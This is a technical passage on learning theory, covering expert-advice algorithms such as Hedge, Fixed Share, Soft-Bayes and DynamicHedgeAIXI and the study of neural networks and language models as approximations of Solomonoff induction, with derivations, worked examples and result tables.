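An agent usually can't know whether any model on its list is right. Prediction with expert advice, a branch of learning theory, assumes nothing about how the data arise. It starts with a list of predictors, called experts, and aims to predict nearly as well as the best of them, whatever the data. *Approximating Solomonoff Induction*, a 2024 note by Kee Siong Ng, discusses such methods as replacements for Solomonoff's mixture. Ng also co-developed MC-AIXI-CTW and the predicate trees.

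### Hedge and Bayes' rule

The basic method is Hedge, also known as exponential weights. At each step, every expert makes a forecast, and Hedge predicts with their weighted average. The weight of expert i is

wᵢ = νᵢ e^(−ηLᵢ),

where νᵢ is its prior weight and Lᵢ its total loss so far. The learning rate η is a positive number that controls how strongly losses affect the weights.

The loss can be any measure of error. If it is log loss and η = 1, the weights are Bayesian posteriors. Suppose expert i gave the successive symbols of a string x the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, which multiply to ρᵢ(x). With natural logarithms:

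1. The total loss is Lᵢ = −ln p₁ − … − ln pₙ = −ln ρᵢ(x).
2. Therefore e^(−Lᵢ) = ρᵢ(x).
3. With η = 1, the weight is wᵢ = νᵢ ρᵢ(x).
4. Dividing by the sum of all weights gives νᵢ ρᵢ(x) / Σ νⱼ ρⱼ(x), which is Bayes' rule.

In the three-model example from the first section, the fair coin has a loss of ln 2 on the first 1, and the other two models have none. The coin's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/4, the same as each of the others, so each model has a third of the total, as in that section's table.

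If the experts are all the semimeasures in Levin's mixture, with prior weights 2^(−K(ν)), Hedge makes exactly Solomonoff's forecasts. Solomonoff's mixture is therefore the limit of Hedge as the list of experts grows to include every such semimeasure. In practice, Hedge can run only a short list of experts, but one of them can be a whole CTW mixture.

### The regret bound

Hedge's regret stays below a constant for every exp-concave loss. A loss ℓ is η-exp-concave if, for every outcome, e^(−ηℓ) is a concave function of the forecast, meaning its value at an average of forecasts is at least the average of its values at those forecasts.

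Let W be the sum of all weights before a step and W′ the sum after it. Each expert's weight shrinks by the factor e^(−η × its loss), so W′/W is the weighted average of these factors. Hedge predicts with the weighted average of the forecasts, so by exp-concavity,

e^(−η × Hedge's loss) ≥ W′/W.

Multiplying these inequalities over all steps cancels every sum except the first and the last. The first sum is 1, and the last is at least as large as any single weight in it. If L is Hedge's total loss, then

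e^(−ηL) ≥ Σ νⱼ e^(−ηLⱼ) ≥ νᵢ e^(−ηLᵢ).

Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

L − Lᵢ ≤ (1/η) ln 1/νᵢ.

Log loss is exp-concave for every η up to 1, because e^(−ηℓ) is the probability raised to the power η. At η = 1, the bound is the dominance inequality. Squared error for forecasts between 0 and 1 is exp-concave for η up to 1/2. With 1,000 equally weighted experts, the regret is therefore at most 6.9 nats (10 bits) for log loss and 13.8 for squared error, however long the sequence is. The number of wrong guesses isn't exp-concave, and for such losses the best general bounds grow with the square root of the number of steps.

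### When every expert is wrong

The regret bound holds even when no expert is right, but low log loss then no longer implies that the forecasts are good in other respects. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) demonstrates this with a simple regression problem.

A fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, x is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and y is noise around 0. On tails, x and y are both exactly 0. The models are polynomials of degree 0 to 50 with the same amount of noise at every x, and this constant noise level is their only error. The constant y = 0 is the best single model under both log loss and squared error, and constant models have substantial prior weight.

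As data accumulated, the posterior nevertheless moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree. After 100 points, the average curve fitted the noise and predicted badly. The same method did very well without the points at (0, 0), even though these points lie exactly on the correct curve.

The mixture's log loss was lower than that of the best single model. A set of curves that meet near the origin and spread out elsewhere can together express certainty at x = 0 and uncertainty elsewhere, which no single polynomial can do. The complicated curves therefore gain weight, even though their average is a worse estimate of y. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that standard Bayes is fine if the goal is low log loss. But a planner uses expected rewards, so the worse estimates could harm it even when its predictor's log loss is excellent.

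They raise each model's likelihood to a power η below 1, which gives the same weights as Hedge with log loss and learning rate η. If one model is 20 bits ahead of another with the same prior weight, it gets about a million times as much weight at η = 1, but only 256 times as much at η = 0.4. The posterior stays closer to the prior, so it takes more evidence to shift weight away from the simple models. Their SafeBayes method learns η from the data. In their example, it chose about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, it predicted almost as well as standard Bayes. Treating η as one more unknown in Bayes' rule did not work, because the correction was much too weak.

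These experiments used artificial data, and Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to determine whether real data cause similar failures. *Approximating Solomonoff Induction* gives the general rule that a rate of 1 is optimal if the true environment is in the class, and otherwise the rate should fall over time.

### Competing with a combination of experts

Bayes' rule can also do badly even in log loss when it is compared with a fixed combination of experts instead of the best single one. Suppose one expert always gives a 1 probability 0.9 and another always gives it 0.1, and the data are 5,000 ones and 5,000 zeros in random order. Both experts lose 17,370 bits, and so does the Bayesian mixture that starts them with equal weights. A predictor that kept the weights equal would forecast 1/2 every time and lose only 10,000 bits. The mixture's weights don't stay near equal, because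 seeing just three more of one symbol than the other makes one expert's weight 729 times the other's.

Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019), in *Soft-Bayes*, analyse a method that does compete with fixed combinations. If expert i gave the latest symbol the probability pᵢ and the combined forecast gave it M, the new weight is

wᵢ × (1 − η + η pᵢ/M).

At η = 1, this update is Bayes' rule. At lower rates, an expert keeps at least a fraction 1 − η of its weight after any mistake, and no expert's share of the total weight rises by more than η in one step. Lowering the rate in Hedge does not protect experts in this way, because an expert that gives the observed symbol probability zero still loses all its weight.

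Orseau and colleagues describe the method as a "slowed down" Bayesian predictor. It is also equivalent to ordinary Bayes with partly sleeping experts, where each expert's forecast pᵢ becomes (1 − η)M + ηpᵢ, which is mostly the combined forecast M. Bayes' rule multiplies the expert's weight by this new forecast divided by M, which gives the formula above.

For N experts over T steps, with a rate chosen for that T, the regret against any fixed combination is at most

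2√(T N ln N) + ln N.

In the example, this is about 341 bits, so Soft-Bayes loses at most 10,341 bits instead of 17,370. The required learning rate η is only about 0.006, which weakens the guarantee if one expert is right. The bound on regret against a single expert with initial weight wᵢ is (1/η) ln 1/wᵢ, so it rises from 1 bit at η = 1 to about 171 bits at the required rate.

Soft-Bayes takes time proportional to N, the number of experts, at each step. A Bayesian average over all possible combinations of the experts has smaller regret, which grows logarithmically with the number of steps T, but nobody knows how to compute it in time linear in N. Exponentiated gradient, a standard method, is about as fast as Soft-Bayes but can move nearly all the weight to one expert in a single step. Orseau and colleagues construct sequences on which its regret grows almost in proportion to T, whatever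 its learning rate.

### When the best expert changes

An expert that becomes the best late in a sequence has to make up its earlier losses before it gains much weight. In *Minimum Description Length Model Selection* (2008), Steven de Rooij calls this slow convergence the catch-up phenomenon. Context Tree Switching deals with it inside each node of a tree. Fixed Share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998, does so for any list of experts. After each Bayesian update, the algorithm takes a fraction α of each expert's weight and divides it equally among the others. With N experts, no weight can then fall much below α/(N − 1), so a new best expert can take over quickly.

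With log loss, Fixed Share is an exact mixture over sequences of experts. A sequence that starts with one of N experts and switches k times in T steps has the prior weight

(1/N) × (α/(N − 1))^k × (1 − α)^(T − 1 − k).

By dominance, the regret against this sequence is at most the logarithm of 1 over its weight. With 10 experts, 1,000 steps, three switches and α = 0.003, this bound is about 42 bits. The bound against a single expert is only 3.3 bits if switching isn't allowed, so allowing it gives a better guarantee when the best sequence has a loss at least 39 bits lower than the best single expert's.

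The best value of α, Fixed Share's switching rate, depends on the data. Paul Volf and Frans Willems treated α as an unknown with its own prior. According to Koolen and de Rooij's *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008), this adds at most 1 + ½ log₂ n bits over n steps to the loss of Fixed Share with the best α, or about 6 bits for 1,000 steps. However, the running time grows with the square of n, which limits the method to moderately small data sets.

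Ng's note uses *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), a later paper by the same two researchers, to arrange these methods on a scale. With α = 0, Fixed Share is an ordinary Bayesian mixture. With α = (N − 1)/N, all weights become equal again after every step, so the predictor learns nothing about the experts. Switching distributions lie in between and slowly lower the switching rate over time, as Context Tree Switching does. They suit a learner that needs to change models often at the start and rarely later.

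### Experts that abstain or arrive late

Experts that may abstain are called specialists. A specialist might predict only on weekends, or not exist until step 10,000. In 2009, Alexey Chernov and Vladimir Vovk found a simple way to include them in Hedge. Whenever a specialist abstains, the algorithm assigns it the combined forecast of the active specialists. This leaves the combined forecast unchanged, and the specialist's loss on that step equals the algorithm's.

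The steps on which a specialist abstains therefore cancel out of the regret. Mourtada and Maillard's *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) gives the resulting bound. If all specialists have equal prior weights, then on the steps when a given specialist is active, the algorithm's total loss exceeds the specialist's by at most

(1/η) ln(number of specialists seen so far).

The algorithm doesn't need to know in advance how many specialists will appear. The GrowingHedge algorithm applies this to experts that arrive over time and then stay.

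### DynamicHedgeAIXI

Yang-Zhao and colleagues use this idea in DynamicHedgeAIXI, their agent that accepts new models from an operator. Memory and computing time are limited, so the agent also has to drop old models. Each specialist is a complete mixture over predicate trees with its own list of predicates. The implementation uses a learning rate of 1 and equal prior weights. Each step works as follows:

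1. Each model estimates the value of every action over the next H steps, using its own tree search.
2. The agent averages these values with the current weights and takes the action with the highest average.
3. When the reward arrives, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that reward.
4. If a model leaves, the agent deletes its weight. A new model enters with the weight e^(−L), where L is the agent's own total log loss so far.

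A new model enters with the weight it would have if it had always predicted exactly as well as the agent. Suppose the agent has had ten models so far and dropped none. Their weights then sum to 10e^(−L), so an eleventh model enters with 1/11 of the total. It can quickly gain most of the weight if it predicts better, and does little harm otherwise.

The models predict states as well as rewards, but only the reward predictions affect the weights. Yang-Zhao and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a model can't gain weight by predicting details irrelevant to reward.

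Averaging action values gives up part of AIXI's exploration. In the earlier example, A always gives 0.5, while B gives 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2. The environments have weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and two steps are left. Suppose each environment has its own specialist. The specialist for environment 1 assigns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 to starting with A, because it would take B next, and 2 to starting with B. The specialist for environment 2 assigns them 1 and 0.5. The weighted averages are 1.2 for A and 1.1 for B, so the agent takes A, whereas AIXI's planner would try B.

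Each specialist plans as if its own model were certainly right, so the calculation gives no value to information that would distinguish the specialists. A stays ahead by 0.1 no matter how many steps remain, so the agent never tries B unless something else, such as random actions, makes it explore.

### The value bound

The main theorem compares the agent's estimates of return with the true values. Over T steps,

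Σ E[(V_ξ − V_μ)²] ≤ 4kH³r² ln |M|.

- **V_ξ** is the agent's estimate of its return over the next H steps, the weighted average of the specialists' estimates.
- **V_μ** is the estimate of the specialist that matches the true environment μ at that time, under that specialist's own policy.
- **E** is the average over histories that μ produces.
- **k** is the number of periods in which a single model is the right one. The paper calls k the number of switches, but then a sequence without switches would have a bound of zero.
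- **H** is the planning horizon, and **r** is the largest possible reward.
- **|M|** is the number of models that the agent has ever had, including those it has dropped.

The factor of H³ appears because each return sums H rewards, which contributes H² to the squared error, and each step's forecast enters up to H returns. The logarithm comes from the entry weights. Yang-Zhao and colleagues show that each new model's share of the total weight is at least 1/|M|², so each period adds at most 2 ln |M| to the bound before the other factors are applied.

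With two periods, a horizon of 10, rewards of at most 1 and 20 models, the bound on the total squared error is about 24,000. Each squared error is at most about 100, so the bound is uninformative for about the first 240 steps. After a million steps, the average squared error is at most 0.024. More generally, the average goes to zero if the number of periods grows more slowly than T and the number of models grows less than exponentially.

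The assumptions are demanding because, at every step, one of the agent's current models must be the true environment, and the true environment can change only to a model that has just been added. The bound also limits only the error of the estimates, not the reward the agent fails to earn.

The theorem needs a further condition, because the weights depend only on reward forecasts that take the next state as given. Suppose two models agree that a good state gives a reward of 1 and a bad state 0, but one gives the action "left" a 90% chance of reaching the good state and the other gives it 10%. Once the state is known, both predict the reward perfectly, so equal starting weights stay equal. If the first model is right, the agent keeps expecting 0.5 per step from "left" instead of 0.9, and the total squared error grows without limit. Scoring the state forecasts too would separate the two models.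 In the experiments, the models kept learning from the data, which makes a lasting disagreement less likely.

### Tests with a simulated operator

Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on biased rock-paper-scissors, a taxi problem and the epidemic problem from the previous section. In the taxi problem, the agent drives on a 2 × 5 grid and picks up a passenger. It gets a reward of 100 for reaching the right destination and a penalty of 1 for hitting a wall.

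A program simulated the human operator. Every 4,000 steps, it replaced the model with the lowest weight with a new one already trained on the preceding 4,000 steps. It drew the new model's predicates from a set of informative predicates and a set of uninformative ones. The informative share started at 5% and rose by 5 percentage points with each replacement. A taxi model used 17 predicates, for example, so at a 50% share, 8 of them were informative.

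The comparison included U-Tree and PARSS-DT, which could use the same predicates as they became available. It also included HedgeAIXI, a version of the agent in which a new model always replaces the one with the lowest weight and inherits that weight. If that weight is a billionth of the total, the new model has to predict about 30 bits better than the others before it has much influence.

The results are averages over five random seeds:

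| Problem | DynamicHedgeAIXI compared with HedgeAIXI | Compared with U-Tree and PARSS-DT |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Both unstable | Less stable than U-Tree, but eventually optimal |
| Taxi | Improved much sooner | Far better than both |
| Epidemic | Improved sooner | Far better than both |

In the taxi and epidemic problems, neither Hedge agent made progress until useful models arrived. Yang-Zhao and colleagues suggest that U-Tree and PARSS-DT failed because they test predicates one at a time, but these problems require many together. In rock-paper-scissors, U-Tree quickly found the two predicates it needed and then stopped changing, while DynamicHedgeAIXI kept moving weight to new models it didn't need.

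The comparison with HedgeAIXI is the most informative, since the two agents differ only in the weight they give a new model when it enters. It supports the rule for new models, at least when later models tend to be better. The simulated operator guaranteed this improvement, so the tests don't show how the agent would do with a person whose suggestions are sometimes worse than the existing models.

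### Advice that the agent did not follow

Ordinary regret scores every expert on the history that occurred. This is a fair test of an expert that only forecasts percepts, though only of its forecasts for the actions taken. It can be badly misleading when an expert recommends actions, because following the advice would have produced a different history.

*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the agent's previous move. One expert always cooperates, and the other always defects.

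Policy regret compares the agent's total reward with the total it would have received by following an expert from the start. The table gives both kinds of regret after 100 rounds, measured against the expert that the agent did not follow.

| The agent always | Its reward | Other expert's reward on the same history | Ordinary regret | Other expert's reward if followed from the start | Policy regret |
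|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 103 | 3 | −100 | 300 | 197 |
| Cooperates | 300 | 400 | 100 | 103 | −197 |

By ordinary regret, the defecting agent did well and the cooperating agent made a mistake in every round, so Hedge with ordinary losses would learn to defect, no matter how long it played. Policy regret correctly ranks the cooperating agent higher.

No algorithm can keep policy regret low in every environment, because some contain traps like the two doors in the earlier example. In Poland and Hutter's "heaven-hell" version, one expert always prays and the other always curses, and a single curse sends the agent to hell forever.

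Poland and Hutter's algorithm, Follow or Explore, handles less extreme cases by leaving an expert in control for several steps at a time. When an expert that always cooperates is in control, a tit-for-tat opponent soon cooperates too, and the expert's score reflects the benefit. At turn t, the algorithm picks a random expert with probability t^(−1/4). Otherwise, it follows the expert with the best record after applying a penalty for complexity and a random adjustment. It learns only from the losses of the experts it put in control.

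The control periods get longer without limit, so the method can eventually detect benefits that take any fixed number of steps to appear. Poland and Hutter prove that the average regret per step shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/10), and that other settings improve this to nearly T^(−1/3). At the slower rate, halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many steps.

The experts can be all programs, with weights of 2^(−length). If each program gets a growing but finite time limit, the algorithm is computable, unlike AIXI. It then does asymptotically as well as any strategy within those limits, as measured on the actual history. This is as good as following the strategy from the start if the strategy can always return the environment to its best states within a fixed number of steps. This is possible against a tit-for-tat opponent, which cooperates again after the agent cooperates for one round.

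Poland and Hutter admit that the bounds are of little practical use except for small classes. One term grows like the 22nd power of 1 over the expert's prior weight. For a 500-bit strategy, that power is 2^11,000. They also consider the algorithm too defensive, since after 10,000 turns it still follows random experts on about 10% of its turns.

In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (2005), Poland and Hutter compared this algorithm with a Bayesian agent that plans ahead like AIXI. The Bayesian agent used a mixture over opponents whose next move depends only on the last round, and usually looked eight rounds ahead. The experts were the 16 fixed rules that choose a move based on both players' moves in the last round. In the table, a "patient" tit-for-tat player cooperates only after the agent has cooperated several times in a row. In Chicken, each player does best by defecting while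 the other cooperates, but both get nothing if both defect.

| Game and opponent | Bayesian agent | Follow or Explore |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat | Learns to cooperate | Learns to cooperate |
| Prisoner's dilemma, patient player (three rounds) | Does not learn to cooperate | Learns to cooperate |
| Stag hunt, patient player (two rounds) | Learns to cooperate only if it looks nine rounds ahead | Learns to cooperate |
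| Chicken, opponent that gives in after three defections | Gives in | Makes the opponent give in |
| Chicken, against each other | Usually wins | Usually gives in |

The Bayesian agent learned much faster. Poland and Hutter ran it for 100 rounds in most games, but needed 20,000 for Follow or Explore. The Bayesian agent was weak at exploration because it didn't plan far enough ahead to account for the benefit of cooperating three times in a row. When the two agents played each other, the faster learner had the advantage. Neither approach was better in every game.

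### Several agents that learn

When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) describes a classic result for Bayesian agents in repeated games. If each agent's mixture gives some weight to the others' actual strategies, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. AIXI agents don't meet this condition, because AIXI is uncomputable and so isn't in its own model class.

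Algorithms with low swap regret don't need such a grain of truth. Swap regret measures how much an agent could have gained by replacing one action with another every time it took the first, for example by defecting whenever it cooperated. According to Ng's note, agents that all minimise swap regret converge to a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no agent gains by departing from its part while the others keep to theirs. For example, suppose that in Chicken a lone defector gets 4 and the other player 1, while joint cooperation gives each player 2 and joint defection gives each 0. The players could take turns defecting and average 2.5 each. Neither would gain by deviating in a single round, because the defector would drop from 4 to 2 and the cooperator from 1 to 0.

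Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to get low swap regret from algorithms like Hedge. A master algorithm runs one copy of Hedge for each action, and each copy outputs probabilities for all actions. The master then finds action probabilities that stay the same when it uses them to pick a copy and samples an action from that copy's output. For example, if the copy for "cooperate" gives cooperating a probability of 0.7 and the copy for "defect" gives it 0.2, the master cooperates with probability 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. Each copy receives a share of the loss equal to the master's probability of playing that copy's action, so its regret measures how much the master would have gained by replacing that action with another. If every copy has low regret, the master has low swap regret.

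Swap regret still takes the other players' moves as given, so it doesn't solve the problem with tit-for-tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, replacing "cooperate" with "defect" raises the reward in every round of any fixed history. The only correlated equilibrium of the single-round game is for both players to defect, so two agents that minimise swap regret end up with 1 per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

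## Neural networks trained to predict like a universal mixture

The exact mixtures in the earlier sections depend on a structure that makes the average computable, such as a context tree or a short list of experts. A neural network can instead learn a mixture's forecasts. It must be trained on sequences from many different sources, but nobody has to write down the sources' probabilities or apply Bayes' rule.

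### How training on log loss produces a mixture

Each training step draws a source ν with probability w(ν), draws a sequence of n symbols from it, and adjusts the network's parameters to lower its log loss on that sequence. Researchers call this meta-training because the network is trained on many sources instead of one.

Over the whole procedure, a sequence x turns up with probability ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), which is the mixture of the sources with prior weights w. Let ρ(x) be the probability that the network gives to x. Its expected total log loss splits into two parts:

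Σ ξ(x) log₂ 1/ρ(x) = Σ ξ(x) log₂ 1/ξ(x) + Σ ξ(x) log₂ ξ(x)/ρ(x).

The sums run over all sequences of n symbols. The first part is the entropy of the training data, which the network can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ξ and ρ, which is never negative and is zero only if ρ equals ξ. The mixture, including its Bayesian updates, is therefore the predictor with the lowest expected loss.

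Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.9, and the other half from a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.1. Among the sequences that begin with a 1, nine in ten come from the first coin, so the next symbol is a 1 in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Among those that begin with two 1s, the next symbol is a 1 in 89%. A network that matches these frequencies makes the same forecasts as one would compute with Bayes' rule.

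The parameters stay fixed after training, so the network has to adapt through the values it computes from its context (the symbols it has received so far). This is called in-context learning. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, carries a fixed-size memory from one symbol to the next. A Transformer, the architecture behind large language models, computes its prediction from all the symbols in a window of limited length.

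*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests of this theory on sources for which the exact mixture is known. Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs trained on coin flips matched the exact Bayesian forecasts, and that their memory corresponded to counts of heads and tails. Later experiments used data with hidden change points, drawn from the prior behind Partition Tree Weighting. Over 256 symbols, the trained networks' total loss differed from the exact algorithm's by only about 0.01 nats. The networks' prior came from their training data, so they did worse on data with a different distribution of change points, as the exact algorithm does.

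### Random programs as training data

If the training sequences are the outputs of a universal machine that reads random bits, the mixture is Solomonoff's M. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, were the first to train networks on such data. They limited the programs' length, running time and output length to make the sampling finite. The resulting mixture approaches M as these limits grow. Some programs stop printing early, and the researchers left the missing symbols out of the loss, so the target is Solomonoff's rescaled predictor instead of the semimeasure M.

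Most random programs print nothing interesting, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also drew programs from a non-uniform distribution, which raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137. They proved that the mixture remains universal under mild conditions, a result similar to Sterkenburg's. One condition is that the distribution over programs must be a proper probability measure. Giving every program of length l a weight of 4^(−l) instead of 2^(−l) violates this condition, and on fair coin flips the resulting mixture infinitely often assigns a probability below 1/3 to the symbol that occurs.

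Their machine runs a seven-instruction variant of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. Each program was limited to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols from an alphabet of 17. The researchers trained plain recurrent networks, two kinds with an external stack or tape as memory, LSTMs and Transformers, each in three sizes. The largest Transformer had six layers, which is tiny by the standards of language models. Every network was trained on 64 million sequences.

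They trained and tested networks on three kinds of data:

- **Variable-order Markov sources:** These are the sources that context tree weighting (CTW) averages over, here with trees up to 24 bits deep. The large Transformer and the large LSTM matched CTW's total loss, and in the example that the researchers show, the Transformer's forecasts almost coincide with CTW's.
- **Algorithmic tasks:** One network had to learn 15 tasks at once, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. Larger networks did better, and the large Transformer was clearly the best.
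- **Random programs:** Larger networks again had lower losses. Outputs of longer programs were harder to predict.

The third test has no exact predictor to compare with, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper bound on the mixture's loss. To compute it, they removed superfluous instructions from the program behind each sequence and took minus the logarithm of the program's prior probability. This is an upper bound because the program is one of the terms in the mixture's sum. All the networks had a lower loss than the bound, but this does not show how close they came to the mixture.

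Some of what the networks learned from random programs carried over to other data. Transformers gained the most on the algorithmic tasks, though accuracy rose only slightly, and LSTMs gained the most on the Markov sources.

All these results are for sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed, while the LSTMs got only gradually worse. CTW works at any length. A network that matches the mixture on its training distribution therefore may not match it elsewhere. In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) suggest that the Transformers failed because they encoded each symbol's absolute position and were never trained on positions above 256. Encoding relative positions might help.

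### Small average errors and rare environments

A real network never quite reaches the minimum loss. Li and Teng analyse a network whose expected total log loss is at most η bits above the minimum, which means that the divergence between ξ and ρ is at most η. For every environment μ with prior weight w in the mixture, they prove that

total expected squared error ≤ 1.10 × (log₂ 1/w + η/w).

The first term has the same form as the bound for the exact mixture. The second comes from approximation and can be far larger. For an environment with a weight of 2^(−20), or 20 bits, and a network with η = 0.001, the first term is 20 and the second is about 1,049. Only one in 1,048,576 training sequences comes from this environment, so the network can lose 1,049 extra bits on each such sequence and raise its average loss by only 0.001 bits.

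No better proof can remove the second term. Li and Teng show this by constructing a predictor that is almost perfect on average but bad in one environment:

1. Take an environment that always produces the same binary sequence, and a prefix of this sequence whose probability q under the mixture is about as small as w.
2. Copy the mixture's forecasts everywhere except for the N symbols that follow this prefix in the sequence. There, give 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each.
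3. Under the mixture, a random sequence reaches any one of the changed forecasts with probability at most q, and each change adds at most one bit of divergence there. The total divergence is therefore at most qN, which stays within η if N is η/q, rounded down.
4. In the chosen environment, every one of the changed forecasts occurs, and each adds 1/2 to the squared error.

With q = 2^(−20) and η = 0.001, the predictor treats 1,048 fully predictable symbols as coin flips, which gives a total squared error of 524. Infinitely many environments in the universal mixture have a suitable prefix, so the worst-case error grows in proportion to η × 2^K(μ), whereas the exact mixture's bound grows only in proportion to K(μ).

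The approximation adds much less error on average over environments. If the test environments have the same weights as in training, it adds at most η ln 2 to the expected squared error, or 0.0007 in the example. The environment with an error of 524 adds little to this average because it has only a millionth of the weight. Li and Teng suggest that this contrast helps explain why language models can do well on broad benchmarks and badly on rare tasks.

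An agent usually acts in only one environment, so the worst-case bound matters more than the average. That bound quickly becomes useless at realistic accuracies. A gap of 0.01 nats, as in the tests with hidden change points, is about 0.014 bits. For a 20-bit environment, this makes η/w about 15,000, although the squared error over 256 binary symbols can't exceed 512.

More training data of the right kind can help. If a test distribution gives no environment more than C times its training weight, the average excess error is at most

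ln 2 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

The excess is measured against the exact mixture for the test distribution. If a designer devotes 1% of the training data to a family of tasks that was previously very rare, C is at most 100 for tests on this family. With η = 0.001, the bound is then about 5.8, assuming the network still comes within 0.001 bits of the new mixture.

The same theorem covers a change of universal machine. If the machines' program lengths differ by up to c bits, the factor in front of η grows like 4^c, which is about a million for c = 10. The choice of machine therefore matters more for an approximate predictor than for an exact one, where it adds only a constant to the bound.

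### Language models as approximate universal predictors

Large language models are trained to minimize log loss on text from many sources, so the argument about mixtures broadly applies to them. Several papers go further and describe them as approximations of Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues write that there is evidence that frontier systems roughly approximate it.

Wan and Mei (2025) give a formal argument for the claim in their title, *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. For any string x, they build a program from a language model, a compressed code for x and a random seed. The program uses the model's forecasts to decompress x and then samples a continuation. Better forecasts give a shorter code, so a lower training loss gives the program more weight. Wan and Mei treat the model's parameters as part of the universal machine, so the parameters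 don't count towards the program's length. Summing the weights over all seeds gives a quantity that never exceeds M(x) and that, once normalised, yields approximately the language model's forecasts.

This construction would work just as well with CTW in place of the language model, because any predictor can serve as a compressor and a designer can build any program into a universal machine. So the argument gives no reason to think that language models are closer to M than other predictors are. It also hides a large constant. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from DeepMind, has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes, so a program that contains them is more than a trillion bits long.

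Compression tests on files unlike the training data show how well a model adapts in context. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues ran such tests on language models trained on text. The table gives the compressed sizes that Genewein and colleagues report, as percentages of the original size. In the last column, the compressed size includes the size of the model.

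| Compressor | Text | Images | Audio | Text, including the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 48.1 |
| PNG (made for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 80.6 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 88.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla compressed images and audio better than the formats designed for them, while the small Transformer doubled the size of the same files. All compressors worked on pieces of 2,048 bytes, the length of the models' context, so gzip could not use repetitions over longer distances. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for models that remain competitive when their own size is counted as part of the compressed output. Models of up to 20 million parameters did,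 but only on the kinds of data they had trained on, and transfer to other kinds was generally weak. The ability to adapt to unfamiliar data thus seems to appear somewhere between 20 million and a billion parameters, though the training data also differed between the studies.

Good compression is still weak evidence that a predictor approximates Solomonoff induction. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that a predictor can exploit repetition and uneven frequencies without giving more weight to shorter programs. They illustrate this with 48 binary sequences generated by simple rules. Given the first 16 bits of each sequence, CTW had a much lower log loss than a small Transformer, but both predicted only about 54% of the next 64 bits correctly. A mixture over the rules that fitted the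 first 16 bits predicted 65% correctly with weights based on program length and 75% with equal weights. The Transformer had trained only on those 16 bits, so little can be concluded from this comparison about meta-trained networks.

Their main experiment tests how well 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters predict sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. It compares them with an exact mixture over 177,591 short programs, which produce constants, repeating patterns and sequences in which the last one or two digits determine the next. The mixture also includes the KT estimator with a weight of 0.1, so by dominance the mixture's total loss can exceed the KT estimator's by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, on any sequence.

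After 24 digits, every language model exceeded this limit on its worst sequence. The best was 4.5 bits behind the KT estimator, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. For comparison, giving each digit a probability of 1/3 results in a total log loss of 38 bits. The researchers tested six of the models on 256 digits. For three of them, the deficit settled between 7 and 13 bits, as it would for a mixture that gives the KT estimator a smaller weight. For the other three, it kept growing.

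The limit of 3.32 bits is stricter than anything Solomonoff induction guarantees, because the KT estimator's weight in Solomonoff's mixture depends on the length of its shortest program, which may be well over 3.32 bits. A deficit that keeps growing is therefore evidence against an approximation, but merely exceeding the limit is not. The test also ignores any probability a model puts on symbols other than the three digits, which reached 83% for one model, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Some results changed when the researchers put spaces between the digits. Zenil and colleagues, who advocate a rival method based on program search, limit their conclusion to models that only predict the next token (a word, part of a word or other symbol). They regard newer systems such as Fable and Astra as hybrids.

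Another test is whether a network's forecasts follow Bayes' rule. If the order of the observations doesn't matter, a Bayesian forecaster's expected next forecast equals its current one. For example, after two 1s and a 0, the KT estimator gives a 1 a probability of 0.625. Another 1 would raise this to 0.7 and a 0 would lower it to 0.5, so the expected next forecast is 0.625 × 0.7 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.625. According to Genewein and colleagues, Fabian Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this property in large language models. When a planner samples long futures from such a model, the forecasts can drift in one direction without any real evidence.

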